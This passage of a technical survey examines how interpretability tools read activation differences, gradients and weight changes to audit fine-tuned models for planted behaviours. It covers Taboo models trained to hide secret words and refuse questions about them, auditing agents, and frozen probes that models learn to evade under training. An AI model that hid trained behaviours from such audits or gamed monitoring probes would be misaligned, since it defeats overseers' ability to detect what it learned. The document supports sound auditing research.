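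Auditors can also use a frozen dictionary to look for something a model is supposed to have lost. Developers of image generators sometimes edit them to stop drawing a particular object, style or character. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained SAEs on the original generator only and encoded activations from both the original and the edited one. Using prompt pairs that differed by one word, such as "cat" and "dog", they found latents that responded to the erased concept in the original model and responded less in the edited one. They then added a few dozen of those latents' directions to the edited model's activations, with strengths based on the original model's values, and checked whether the concept reappeared in the images.

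Erased objects often came back. After one common erasure method, an image classifier found cats in 74% of the test images, compared with none when the same strengths were assigned to randomly chosen latents. Monet's style did not come back after any of the six methods. The highest figures are somewhat inflated because, for each concept and method, the researchers report whichever of two ways of choosing layers gave the better test result. In some images, only the texture or parts of the erased object came back.

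The random latents rule out that just any disturbance of this size would bring the concept back, but they don't show that the edited model still contained it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may have supplied the concept from outside, since both the dictionary and the strengths came from the original generator. Erasure is also a favourable case for a dictionary fit on the original model, because the dictionary has latents for what the edit removed but may have none for a behaviour that fine-tuning added.

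Their method makes the reuse safer by adding the change in the SAE's output to the original activation. This leaves the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct untouched, so reconstruction errors do not damage the generator's activations. In one case, they degraded the dictionary until its explained variance fell from 0.78 to 0.47, and the concept came back just as often.

### Probes and lenses

A probe depends on far less of the information in an activation than an SAE or an NLA does, so it should keep working after more fine-tuning. The direct evidence is limited but positive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) identifies a single earlier study of the question, by Shrivastava and Holtzman in 2025, which found that probes trained on base models often work on their instruction-tuned versions. The 2026 paper tests reasoning models made by distillation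 (training on another model's outputs) and finds that a probe for harmful requests transfers even though the relevant direction rotates.

A probe can still work after the direction it was fit to has rotated. Suppose the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turns by 60 degrees. The gap between the two groups, measured along the probe's old weights, is now half as wide. If the gap was originally ten times as large as the spread within each group, it is still five times as large, and the probe ranks the requests almost perfectly. However, the halfway point between the groups may have moved, so the old offset $b$ can give wrong answers even when the ranking is fine. A probe that started with little margin could fail after a much smaller rotation.

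A shift that affects every input is harder to notice. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses truth probes to track what a model believes as it is fine-tuned. The probes are trained on the unmodified model's activations for 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. The paper first checks that probes trained on some of these subjects work on the others, but this doesn't show that they still work after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, every score changes by $w^\top c$. When this change is positive, the model appears more confident in every statement, true or false. The gap between the scores of known truths and known falsehoods is a safer measure because the shift cancels.

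The risk is greater when fine-tuning depends on the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models to lower the scores of probes for unwanted behaviour. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour continues, and compares frozen probes with probes updated or retrained as the model changes. A probe that transfers well under ordinary fine-tuning may therefore still fail on a model trained against it.

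Whether a lens is out of date depends on which of its parts come from the original model. The logit lens has no outdated parts if an auditor runs it with the fine-tuned model's own normalisation and output matrix. A borrowed tuned lens still uses the matrix and constant fitted on the original model, and a borrowed Jacobian lens still uses the original model's derivatives. But even an up-to-date lens can be uninformative. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, built Taboo models from Qwen3-8B and found that features common to all assistant responses dominated the logit lens at layer 18. They had to subtract the original model's average activation to see the secret words, and this subtraction has the same problems as difference vectors.

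### Activation oracles with blind spots

In that paper, Bersia and Gaintseva mainly study what happens when someone retrains an activation oracle on the fine-tuned model. They made Taboo models for five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), trained oracles on activations from either the original Qwen model or one of the Taboo models, and asked each oracle to name the secret words. An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model might seem the best choice for reading that model.

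Oracles from models with the same secret as the model being tested did worst. On the models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on Taboo data, they named the secret word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles from Taboo models with a different secret and 94% for the oracle from the original model. Counting near misses such as close synonyms raised these figures to 51%, 86% and 99%. Some of the Taboo models had also learned to refuse direct questions about the secret. All the oracles did worse on these, and the differences between them were smaller.

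The information had apparently reached the oracle. Linear probes at a late layer of the oracle could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, although the oracle's own output stage ranked it poorly. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the probes may have recognised the individual models instead of the words. Bersia and Gaintseva note this possibility for their probes on the Taboo models' activations, since activations from the same models appeared in both the training and test data. A second experiment strengthens the case, because removing the oracle's fine-tuning only from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word.

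The likely cause is that nearly all of a Taboo model's activations contain a trace of its secret, whatever the prompt. When an oracle is trained on the "leaf" model, that trace accompanies every training question but almost never helps answer it, so training favors ignoring it. An SAE's encoder bias has a similar effect when it offsets the average activation. In both cases, the tool discounts whatever is constant in its training data. If fine-tuning added the constant part, retraining the tool can hide what an auditor wants to find.

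The blind spots were specific to particular words. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave their activations to both oracles. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. An auditor could use this by comparing oracles trained on several models, although the evidence so far covers one base model and five words. The failing oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so their outputs gave little warning of the failure.

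## Tests on models with planted behaviours

A reading of an activation difference is easier to judge when someone already knows what fine-tuning changed. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour, such as the Taboo models. Tools that nobody adapted to differences have often found the planted behaviour in these models. The algebra gives several reasons to expect poor results, since verbalizers and lenses erase the length of a difference, and subtraction removes the component that all activations share.

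### The Activation Difference Lens

The most influential of these results come from the Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced. An auditor who uses it has the original and fine-tuned models but not the fine-tuning data, and works through three steps:

1. Average the middle-layer activation differences at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, and read the averages through the logit lens and a rescaled Patchscope.
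2. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding $\alpha$ times an average difference at every token while the model answers 20 unrelated chat prompts. Another language model searches for the largest $\alpha$ at which the answers still make sense.
3. Give the token lists, the steered answers and the unsteered answers to an agent (GPT-5 in the main experiments), which proposes a description of the training goal. The agent can also put a limited number of questions to both models.

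Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six gave bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six were Taboo models. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering made it put cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

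A grader that knew the training goals judged between 20% and 80% of the Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant at each organism's best position. The logit lens did worse. The researchers compared agents that had this information with agents that saw only the unsteered answers, to test whether it helps someone who doesn't know the training goal. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

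| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and it remained when the researchers replaced the agent and the grader with other language models. But a 2 is a modest grade. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the agent only has to identify the topic to earn a 2, and higher grades require some of the specific false facts. The method therefore usually finds the subject of the training data and less often what the model learned from them. The agents without the lens also did very well on the Taboo models, whose outputs openly reveal that they are playing the game, so the lens's advantage comes mainly from the other organisms.

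### Why unrelated text reveals the training topic

Surprisingly, the first five tokens of a random web page can reveal something about cakes. Minder and colleagues propose that this results from a kind of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing "baking" on every input. Averaging over 10,000 samples cancels most of what varies between texts but leaves this constant shift intact.

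They tested the explanation by removing the push. With $\bar\delta$ for the average difference, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$. The new activation combines that part from the original model with the rest from the fine-tuned one. If the push is a shortcut for predicting the fine-tuning data, removing it should make predictions worse on those data and better on other text.

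Replacing the activation along the directions the lens found made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three small models tested. Predictions on pretraining text improved for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They got slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B, but no more than when the researchers replaced the activation along unrelated directions. These control directions were differences between pairs of the original model's activations, a stricter control than random vectors, which the model might ignore. The test shows that the lens found something the fine-tuned model uses.

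The planted facts also shift the activations strongly. In a further experiment, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, so the difference included the effects of chat training as well as those of the planted false facts. The agents did about as well as before. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace, presumably because chat data have no single topic. Adapting vision-language models to a specialised domain left a trace more readable than that of chat training but less readable than that of the planted facts.

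As expected, diluting the training data weakened the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of unrelated web text. Even the smallest addition made the trace much less readable. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Llama model, the trace disappeared almost immediately, but the model also lost much of its belief in the false facts. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs, and some relevant tokens remained in Qwen's lists throughout.

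### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If narrow training data produce the trace, models that acquire the same behaviour by other means may be harder to interpret. To test this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food in conversations about food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters.

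Each behaviour came in up to seven versions. For six of them, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on example chats, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse answers (a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO). They used each kind of data with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, more realistic version, called integrated DPO, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training and changed or added less than 2.5% of its several hundred thousand answer pairs.

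They also adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the models trained to have a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method might do better on one model simply because its behaviour is stronger. The OLMo models with integrated training mentioned submarines in 80.5% of their answers to military prompts, favoured Italian food in 11.5% of answers about food, and stated a false fact in 30.6% of answers about cakes. All three behaviours were rare on general prompts.

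Finally, they trained 96 students by distillation, each on the answers of a teacher from the other model family. Most of the teachers were the organisms, and the rest were ordinary models with the behaviour written into their prompts. The students also roughly matched their teachers' behaviour.

#### Oracle readings

Szablewski and colleagues gave activation oracles the difference in activations between each organism and its original model on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The oracles answered only generic questions about what the activations contained. A language model that didn't know the behaviour read the answers and guessed what fine-tuning had introduced, and judges checked the guesses.

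| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO organisms only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

To estimate the noise floor, the researchers applied the judge for one behaviour to guesses about models with a different planted behaviour. If the submarine judge marks a guess about an Italian-food model as a match, for example, the match must be spurious. The highest floor was 6.4%, and nearly all the spurious matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At the later of the two layers, the floor was zero. The 41.1% is therefore a real success for a tool trained only on whole activations, but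 the 5.6% is below the highest floor and could be noise.

It is uncertain why distillation hides a behaviour so well. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model. A student never sees that style, because it learns from the teacher's answers, where the behaviour is mixed in with ordinary ones. Their results for submarines fit this idea only loosely. When models showed the behaviour at the same rate, it was generally harder to read from those trained on newly generated data than from those trained on rewritten answers from existing datasets. Nobody has identified which feature of the data was responsible.

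#### Lens readings

For the two lenses, the researchers averaged differences over 10,000 chat exchanges and looked at 35 token positions around the start of the answer. A judge picked the relevant tokens from the top 100, and the score was their total probability, averaged over positions. Many scores fell below the noise floor. Layer 7 is the middle of OLMo's 16 layers and is equivalent to the layer that Minder and colleagues used. At that layer, only submarine models ever scored above the noise floor.

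The last layer was more informative, although not for every organism:

| OLMo submarine model | Submarine mentions on military prompts | Lens score on the difference | Lens score on the organism's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | below 0.00002 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 | below 0.00002 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 | below 0.00002 |
| Example chats, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 | below 0.00002 |
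| Example chats, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 | below 0.00002 |

The scores on the difference vary by a factor of 20 among models that mention submarines about equally often, and are thousands of times higher than the scores on the organisms' own activations. Subtraction causes problems for the lens, but here it also removed everything that would otherwise have hidden the word.

The later study differs from the earlier one partly in its scoring. According to the algebra, the ranking of tokens for a difference should be more trustworthy than their probabilities. Minder and colleagues counted relevant tokens in the top 20, so a relevant token in fifth place with a probability of 0.3% would count as one hit in twenty. In the later study, the same token would add only 0.003 to the score. Szablewski and colleagues also did not use the Patchscope, which worked better than the logit lens in the earlier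 study.

The Jacobian lens gave results broadly similar to the logit lens, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept the best of three layers for each model, and the two lenses are identical by construction at the last layer. They also fitted the Jacobian lens on the original model and combined it with the output matrix of the model with the planted behaviour. The Jacobian lens would be most likely to show an advantage at earlier layers, but at the middle layer most of the logit-lens scores it could improve on were no better than noise.

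#### Steering and SAE readings

Steering with the differences also gave uneven results. It worked much better at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines. No method did well overall on the false facts about cakes. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, most scores barely changed, so chance in training does not seem to explain the differences between versions. They had the resources to check this only for the cake models, whose behaviour was the hardest to read.

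SAEs did worst, even though the researchers encoded the original and fine-tuned Gemma models' activations separately, as the algebra supports. They used a public dictionary of 16,384 latents and ranked the latents by how much their coefficients had increased. A judge then checked whether the top latents' published labels were relevant to the planted behaviour. On 50 general prompts, only one of twelve organisms exceeded its noise floor, with 6.2% of the top latents relevant against a floor of 5.7%. The highest Italian-food score was 7.0%, below its floor of 7.5%.

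On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded the floor. The dictionary could evidently represent the behaviour when it was active, but an auditor would have had to know which topic to try. The floors are rough because each is based on only seven control scores. The negative result is weak evidence about the bias and sign problems, because encoding first avoids them. It could instead come from reconstruction errors that hide a faint difference, labels too vague for the judge to recognise, or the choice of a single late layer.

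### Whether mixing in unrelated data hides the behaviour

The two studies got different results when they diluted the training data with unrelated samples. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, adding one unrelated sample for every ten training documents made the trace much fainter. Szablewski and colleagues added one for every training document, and the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons between OLMo models, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four. The usable logit-lens scores tended to show lower readability with mixing, as in the submarine table. There were too few steering results to draw a conclusion.

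Matching the behaviour probably accounts for some of this. Minder and colleagues held the number of training documents fixed, so adding other text could weaken both the behaviour and the trace. Szablewski and colleagues compensated for any weakening. With DPO, for example, they trained the mixed version of the OLMo cake model on about 6,750 cake examples and the unmixed version on about 2,700, at the same learning rate. The extra examples may have restored the trace along with the behaviour.

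This can't be the full explanation, because in the Qwen and Gemma models of the earlier study the trace faded much more than the false beliefs did. The studies also differ in almost everything else. Minder and colleagues diluted only synthetic documents and read the first tokens of web text, while Szablewski and colleagues used three kinds of training and read activations from chats. About 36% of the chat data they mixed in was duplicates, which may have made the dilution less effective. An experiment that varied the mixing ratio with the behaviour both matched and unmatched, and with the same readout, would resolve most of the disagreement. Until then, an auditor shouldn't assume that a mixed organism is a hard test or that an unmixed one is easy.

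### Word analogies

Before testing NLAs on differences between models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested them on word analogies, such as king − man + woman, using 30,176 combinations of 573 word pairs. At the word's own token, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer, which is "queen" in this example.

An NLA could name the answer to an analogy without using the arithmetic. It might describe one of the added words and drift to a related one, or the third word might suggest the answer by itself, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". The researchers checked both possibilities. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the answer even more often, 91% to 95% of the time. When the researchers kept only the analogies for which descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the answer, descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77% to 82% of the time.

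The NLA may still be ignoring the subtraction. Neither control tests the sum of the two added words without the subtraction, and $h(\text{king})+h(\text{woman})$ might well lead an NLA to "queen". The subtracted word is nearly absent from the descriptions, which shows that the NLA doesn't mistake subtraction for addition, but an NLA that ignored the subtraction wouldn't mention that word either.

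The result also depends on which token's activations the researchers read. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the rate ranged from 54% for Qwen to 93% for Llama. One token later, at the name of the role, it was below 2% for every model.

### Secret words and false hits

For the audit, the researchers computed differences between their 80 Taboo models and the four original models, using 20 prompts that never mentioned secrets or games. They described each difference four times and counted a success if any description contained the secret word.

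The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the system prompt or the markers around it. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation difference at these positions is the same for every prompt. An NLA applied there tends to find the secret word on nearly every prompt or on none. Within the user's prompt, the rates for individual models were mostly below 30% but more even. For most of the models, an NLA found the word at one or more positions. An auditor could sometimes recover it without designing a prompt or having the fine-tuned model generate any text.

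The generous scoring makes these rates look better than they are. If an NLA named some word in 5% of its descriptions regardless of the input, at least one of four independent descriptions would name it 19% of the time. With a single description per difference, pooled over all positions, the Qwen NLA named the right word 13.7% of the time for one group of seven Taboo models and 9.2% for another. (Those rates are for the original NLA, before any retraining on differences.)

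The NLAs seemed to find "book", one of the twenty secrets, very reliably, but the Qwen NLA also named it for 40% of the differences from models with other secrets. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser degree. Most other words appeared far more often for the right model than for the wrong ones, so the successes as a whole are real. An auditor with only one fine-tuned model could not have known that "book" was a false hit and that "leaf", for example, was not.

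Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted phrases about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret". These often appeared at different positions from the secret word itself, perhaps because the descriptions are short and mentioning one idea leaves little room for the other. The list of phrases came from a language model and is broad, so this evidence is less reliable.

### Three tools in the same audit

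The same study put the tools into the agent pipeline of Minder and colleagues, using three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad advice. The agents with interpretability tools asked no questions, while the agent without them could ask five.

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | No interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
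| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

On every organism, the agent scored higher with any of the three tools than without one. The ranking of the tools is less certain, because it rests on three organisms made from one original model, and the oracle ranked first on one organism and last among the tools on another. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a remark about format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent saw these remarks in nearly every description but the subject of the training only in some, so it gave the format too much weight. The NLA's lower score may therefore be partly due to how the agent read its descriptions.

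Karvonen and colleagues had earlier compared their oracle with the Activation Difference Lens in the same pipeline, on six organisms trained on the same three topics. Both tools averaged about 2 out of 5. Half of the training data for these organisms was ordinary chat, but the lower grades do not confirm that such mixing hides a behaviour, because the original models were also different and most of the organisms gave bad advice only on their own topic. The higher grades require an agent to notice misalignment, and these organisms showed little of it. A 2 means that the agent identified the topic, so both tools still helped agents do that on mixed organisms.

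The oracle also needed much less tuning. It received each difference with one fixed question, whereas the Activation Difference Lens used about 100 trial answers to set the steering strength. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and was not trained to express uncertainty.

### Why the readings succeed as often as they do

#### Constant traces

The strong, constant shift that narrow training adds to a model's activations explains more of these results than anything else. It survives averaging and appears on unrelated text, which explains why the NLAs found secret words before the user's prompt began. If this explanation is right, readings should get worse when training is less narrow. They did for the integrated DPO organisms and most of the distilled ones, even though the behaviour was just as frequent.

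A different experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests the same thing. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with their own attributes, such as a favourite food and sport. These models have no single fact to represent all the time, and oracles reading the open models' activations named the right attribute only about 14% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the oracles read whole activations and the models themselves had a poor grasp of the facts when asked about them in a different form.

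The logit lens discards a vector's length, which is an advantage when fine-tuning leaves a weak trace like this one. The OLMo model with the lens score of 0.687 mentioned submarines on only 0.4% of general prompts, so whatever fine-tuning added was too weak to change most of its answers, but the logit lens scaled it up to full size. This helps only if there is a trace to amplify, and an auditor doesn't know in advance whether there is one.

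#### Readouts that are close to linear

Some of the tools work reasonably well on activation differences. The logit lens ranks tokens correctly when a difference is nearly perpendicular to the activation, and it preserves sign. Steering adds the difference to real activations, which restores the shared component and is algebraically appropriate. In Minder and colleagues' main experiments, the agent received steered answers and token lists together, so its high grades partly reflect a method that suits differences well.

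The case for near-linearity is weaker for verbalizers. The analogies suggest that NLAs respond sensibly to sums, but those sums still included the average activation. Activation oracles add the inserted vector to a placeholder's own activation, so their later layers at least receive something built on an ordinary activation. But the vectors they were trained on also contained the shared component from the layer under study, which a difference lacks. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think differences are probably unfamiliar inputs for NLAs for the same reason. A direct test would be to have the verbalizer describe both the difference $\delta$ and $m+\delta$, where $m$ is the average activation, and compare how often each description reveals the planted behaviour.

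#### Favourable graders and settings

Some scores are clearly too high. Minder and colleagues gave their grader the answer and reported the best score from five positions. Szablewski and colleagues similarly kept the best layer for each model. Minder and colleagues also left one organism out of the token comparison because its Patchscope results at the first token contained many coding terms, which inflated the relevance scores. Their baselines, the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models, wouldn't identify words that appear after any fine-tuning, as "book" did with the Qwen NLA.

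Steering strength also affects the scores. In an informal check, Szablewski and colleagues steered every version of a behaviour at the lowest strength the coherence grader had chosen for any of them, and the high scores tended to fall. When they used the highest strength instead, the low scores did not rise. So a well-chosen strength helps expose a trace but apparently can't create one.

Generous grading doesn't explain the main successes. The agents that proposed the descriptions didn't know the training goals, and the same graders gave much lower scores to the agents without interpretability tools. The oracles' 41.1% is also far above the floor from mismatched judges.

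These scores can't measure the rate of false alarms, meaning how often an agent would report a hidden goal in a model that has none, because every organism had a planted behaviour and the agents' task was to name it. The mismatched judges show only how often a guess happens to fit the wrong behaviour. The false-alarm rate could be high even for a tool that does well on all the organisms, since an oracle or an NLA produces a fluent description of any difference.

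## Demonstrations on gradients, attribution scores and weight changes

Gradients and weight changes are less like ordinary activations than any difference vector is. Researchers have nonetheless applied the logit lens to both, trained language models to describe weight changes, and used gradients from one model to predict how another will behave.

### Why a gradient is a different kind of vector

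Suppose someone records the second coordinate of every activation in units one tenth the size. The recorded values become ten times larger, but the model does not change. The matching entry of a gradient is the change in a score per unit of that coordinate, so it becomes ten times smaller.

For a two-dimensional example, take the score $M=h_1+h_2$, whose gradient $g$ is $(1,1)$, and a mean-difference direction $v$ that is also $(1,1)$:

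| Coordinates | $v$ | $g$ | $g^\top v$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second coordinate in smaller units | (1, 10) | (1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.20 |

For any invertible matrix $D$ that changes the coordinates of activations, the general rule is

$$h'=Dh,\qquad g'=(D^{-1})^\top g,\qquad g'^\top h'=g^\top h.$$

The product $g^\top v$ is the rate at which the score changes along $v$, which is a fact about the model, but the cosine divides this product by two lengths that depend on the units. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that the cosine between two activations also changes with the coordinates. Two activations that are parallel in one coordinate system are still parallel in every other, whereas a gradient and an activation can be parallel in one system and not in another.

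Researchers routinely make such changes of coordinates, for example when they standardise activations before training a probe. The model's own coordinates are arguably special, because its normalisation layers compute the length of activations in them. However, the model never computes an angle between an activation and a gradient.

A list of partial derivatives $g$ gives a direction of steepest ascent only after someone has chosen how to measure distance. If a matrix $G$ defines that choice, the direction is $G^{-1}g$. Using $g$ itself means treating the chosen coordinates as perpendicular and equally scaled, as *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) notes about plain gradient steps. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a mountaineer who climbs at right angles to the contour lines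 on a map, and who takes a different route if the map is sheared.

The covariance matrix of the activations is a reasonable choice for $G^{-1}$, since $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,g$ transforms as an activation does. The same correction turns a linear probe's weights into a concept's direction, as expected, since those weights are the gradient of the probe's score.

A cosine between a gradient and a direction can still be informative if the conclusion depends only on its sign. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between Qwen2.5-7B's negative loss gradient, which points towards lower loss, and a mean-difference direction for evil, using training data full of "evil" answers. Before training, the average cosine was 0.0122, so the data pushed activations towards evil. When the researchers added the evil direction to the activations, which is meant to stop the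 model from learning the trait, the average became −0.0214.

Such small values would mean little for one token, since random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.017. But the cosine along a random direction was close to zero when averaged over many tokens. The sign of each token's cosine doesn't depend on the coordinates, because $g^\top v$ doesn't. The sign of the average is slightly less reliable, since a change of units alters how much each token counts.

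Grant and colleagues also manipulated this component of the gradient during one epoch of training. Forcing it to push away from evil reduced the model's score for evil answers from 90.0 to 0.5 out of 100, while the same manipulation along a random direction had no effect. Removing the component left the score at 89.6. So the component can control whether the model acquires the trait, but the model can also acquire it without the component.

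Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built directions for the same concepts from activations and from gradients, across 15 tasks and ten models. Directions built from activations were best at detecting a concept. When the researchers could choose the layer, mean differences between activation gradients changed the model's output about twice as much as ordinary mean differences did. Without that choice, the advantage largely disappeared.

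Position may explain part of the gap. In this set-up, activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word appears in the text, whereas gradients can come from the position where the model predicts it. These directions were also built from gradients, so the result doesn't show that a tool built for activations works on gradients.

### Backward Lens

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed demonstration of such a reading. It examines what happens when a model learns one new answer to one prompt, such as "Paris" as the continuation of "Lionel Messi plays for".

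#### The gradient of a weight matrix

Let a layer compute $z_i=Wx_i$ at token position $i$. The backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back towards the input, produces a vector $\delta_i=\partial L/\partial z_i$ at each position. It records how the loss $L$ changes with each entry of the layer's output. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the gradient of the matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,x_i^\top.$$

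Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector, so it has rank one. The sum therefore has rank at most $n$. Katz and colleagues checked this on 100 prompts with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the prompt length more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer the rank was one, because only the final token's output affects the loss there.

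This reduces the number of vectors that need to be read. Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, so reading its gradient neuron by neuron would take 4,096 applications of the logit lens. The Messi prompt has six tokens, so its gradient can be read from six vectors.

Which vectors the lens can read depends on the matrix. An MLP's first matrix reads from the residual stream, so its inputs $x_i$ have the right number of entries for the lens. Reading them is close to the lens's normal use because they are ordinary vectors from the forward pass. The second matrix writes to the stream, so its $\delta_i$ have the right number of entries. Of the two, only the $\delta_i$ are a new kind of object for the lens.

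#### Imprint and shift

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient. For a single token, running the updated layer again on the same input gives

$$(W-\eta\,\delta x^\top)\,x=Wx-\eta\,\|x\|^2\,\delta.$$

The update to the first matrix adds a positive or negative multiple of $x$ to each neuron's weights, so similar inputs will then activate that neuron more or less strongly. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint. The update to the second matrix moves the layer's output along $-\delta$, which they call the shift. Together, the two changes make the MLP push its output towards the new answer when it receives this particular input.

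#### Why the target is at the bottom of the list

At the top of the model, $\delta$ has a simple form. Let $w_k$ be token $k$'s row of the output matrix $W_U$, $p_k$ the probability the model gives that token, and $t$ the target. Ignoring the final normalisation,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=(p_t-1)\,w_t+\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,w_k.$$

The target has a negative coefficient and every other token a positive one. If the target is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 1% and "Barcelona" 60%, the coefficients are $-0.99$ and $+0.60$. The lens ranks "Barcelona" near the top and "Paris" near the bottom. Gradient descent subtracts this vector, so the update promotes "Paris" and suppresses "Barcelona". Someone who looked only at the top tokens would wrongly conclude that the update promotes "Barcelona".

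The readings match the prediction. For the Messi prompt in Llama 2, the top tokens at the last position included "Barcelona" and "Argentina", and "Paris" was second from the bottom in several later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the target was consistently among the least probable tokens in the readings of the final token's vector, except in the earliest layers. The pattern extends so far down because the residual stream carries a copy of the top-level vector back to every earlier layer.

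The formula also explains why the lens can work on a gradient. Near the output, the gradient is a weighted sum of rows of $W_U$, and the lens compares it with those same rows. In earlier layers, derivatives of the layers above mix other vectors into $\delta$, so this argument is weaker. No similar argument applies to an SAE or an activation verbalizer.

#### Vectors close to zero

Most of the vectors $\delta_i$ are tiny, and their readings are misleading. Katz and colleagues read the gradients of individual neurons in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium for the Messi edit:

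| Length of the neuron's gradient | Top tokens | Bottom tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | Paris, Paris, Marse | ufact, Logged, otomy |
| 0.033 | ufact, Gerr, sheriff | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| 0.001 | a comma, the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Dialogue |
| 0 (the zero vector) | a comma, the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Companies |

"Paris" moves from one end of the ranking to the other because each neuron's gradient is a shared vector multiplied by that neuron's own activation, which can be positive or negative. The third row is unrelated to Paris and nearly identical to the reading of a zero vector.

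A vector's length normally doesn't affect the logit lens's output, but it does when the vector is very short. GPT-2's normalisation divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + 10^{-5}}$ and then adds a learned constant. For most vectors the $10^{-5}$ is negligible. But a vector of length 0.001 with 1,024 entries has a variance of about $10^{-9}$, so normalisation leaves it at about 1% of the usual size, and the learned constant determines the tokens.

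Rescaling each vector before applying the lens made "Paris" and related words appear in more places. As with faint activation differences, though, the tokens should be reported with the vectors' original lengths. In GPT-2 XL, the long vectors were mainly at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

#### An edit without a backward pass

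If the account is right, a researcher should be able to imitate the update without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues ran the prompt once, recorded the input $x_n$ to one MLP's second matrix at the last token, and changed that matrix to $W+\eta\,w_t x_n^\top$. They tested this on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 factual edits. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The correct answer is the new one for the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and the original one for related prompts that the edit should not affect.

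| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
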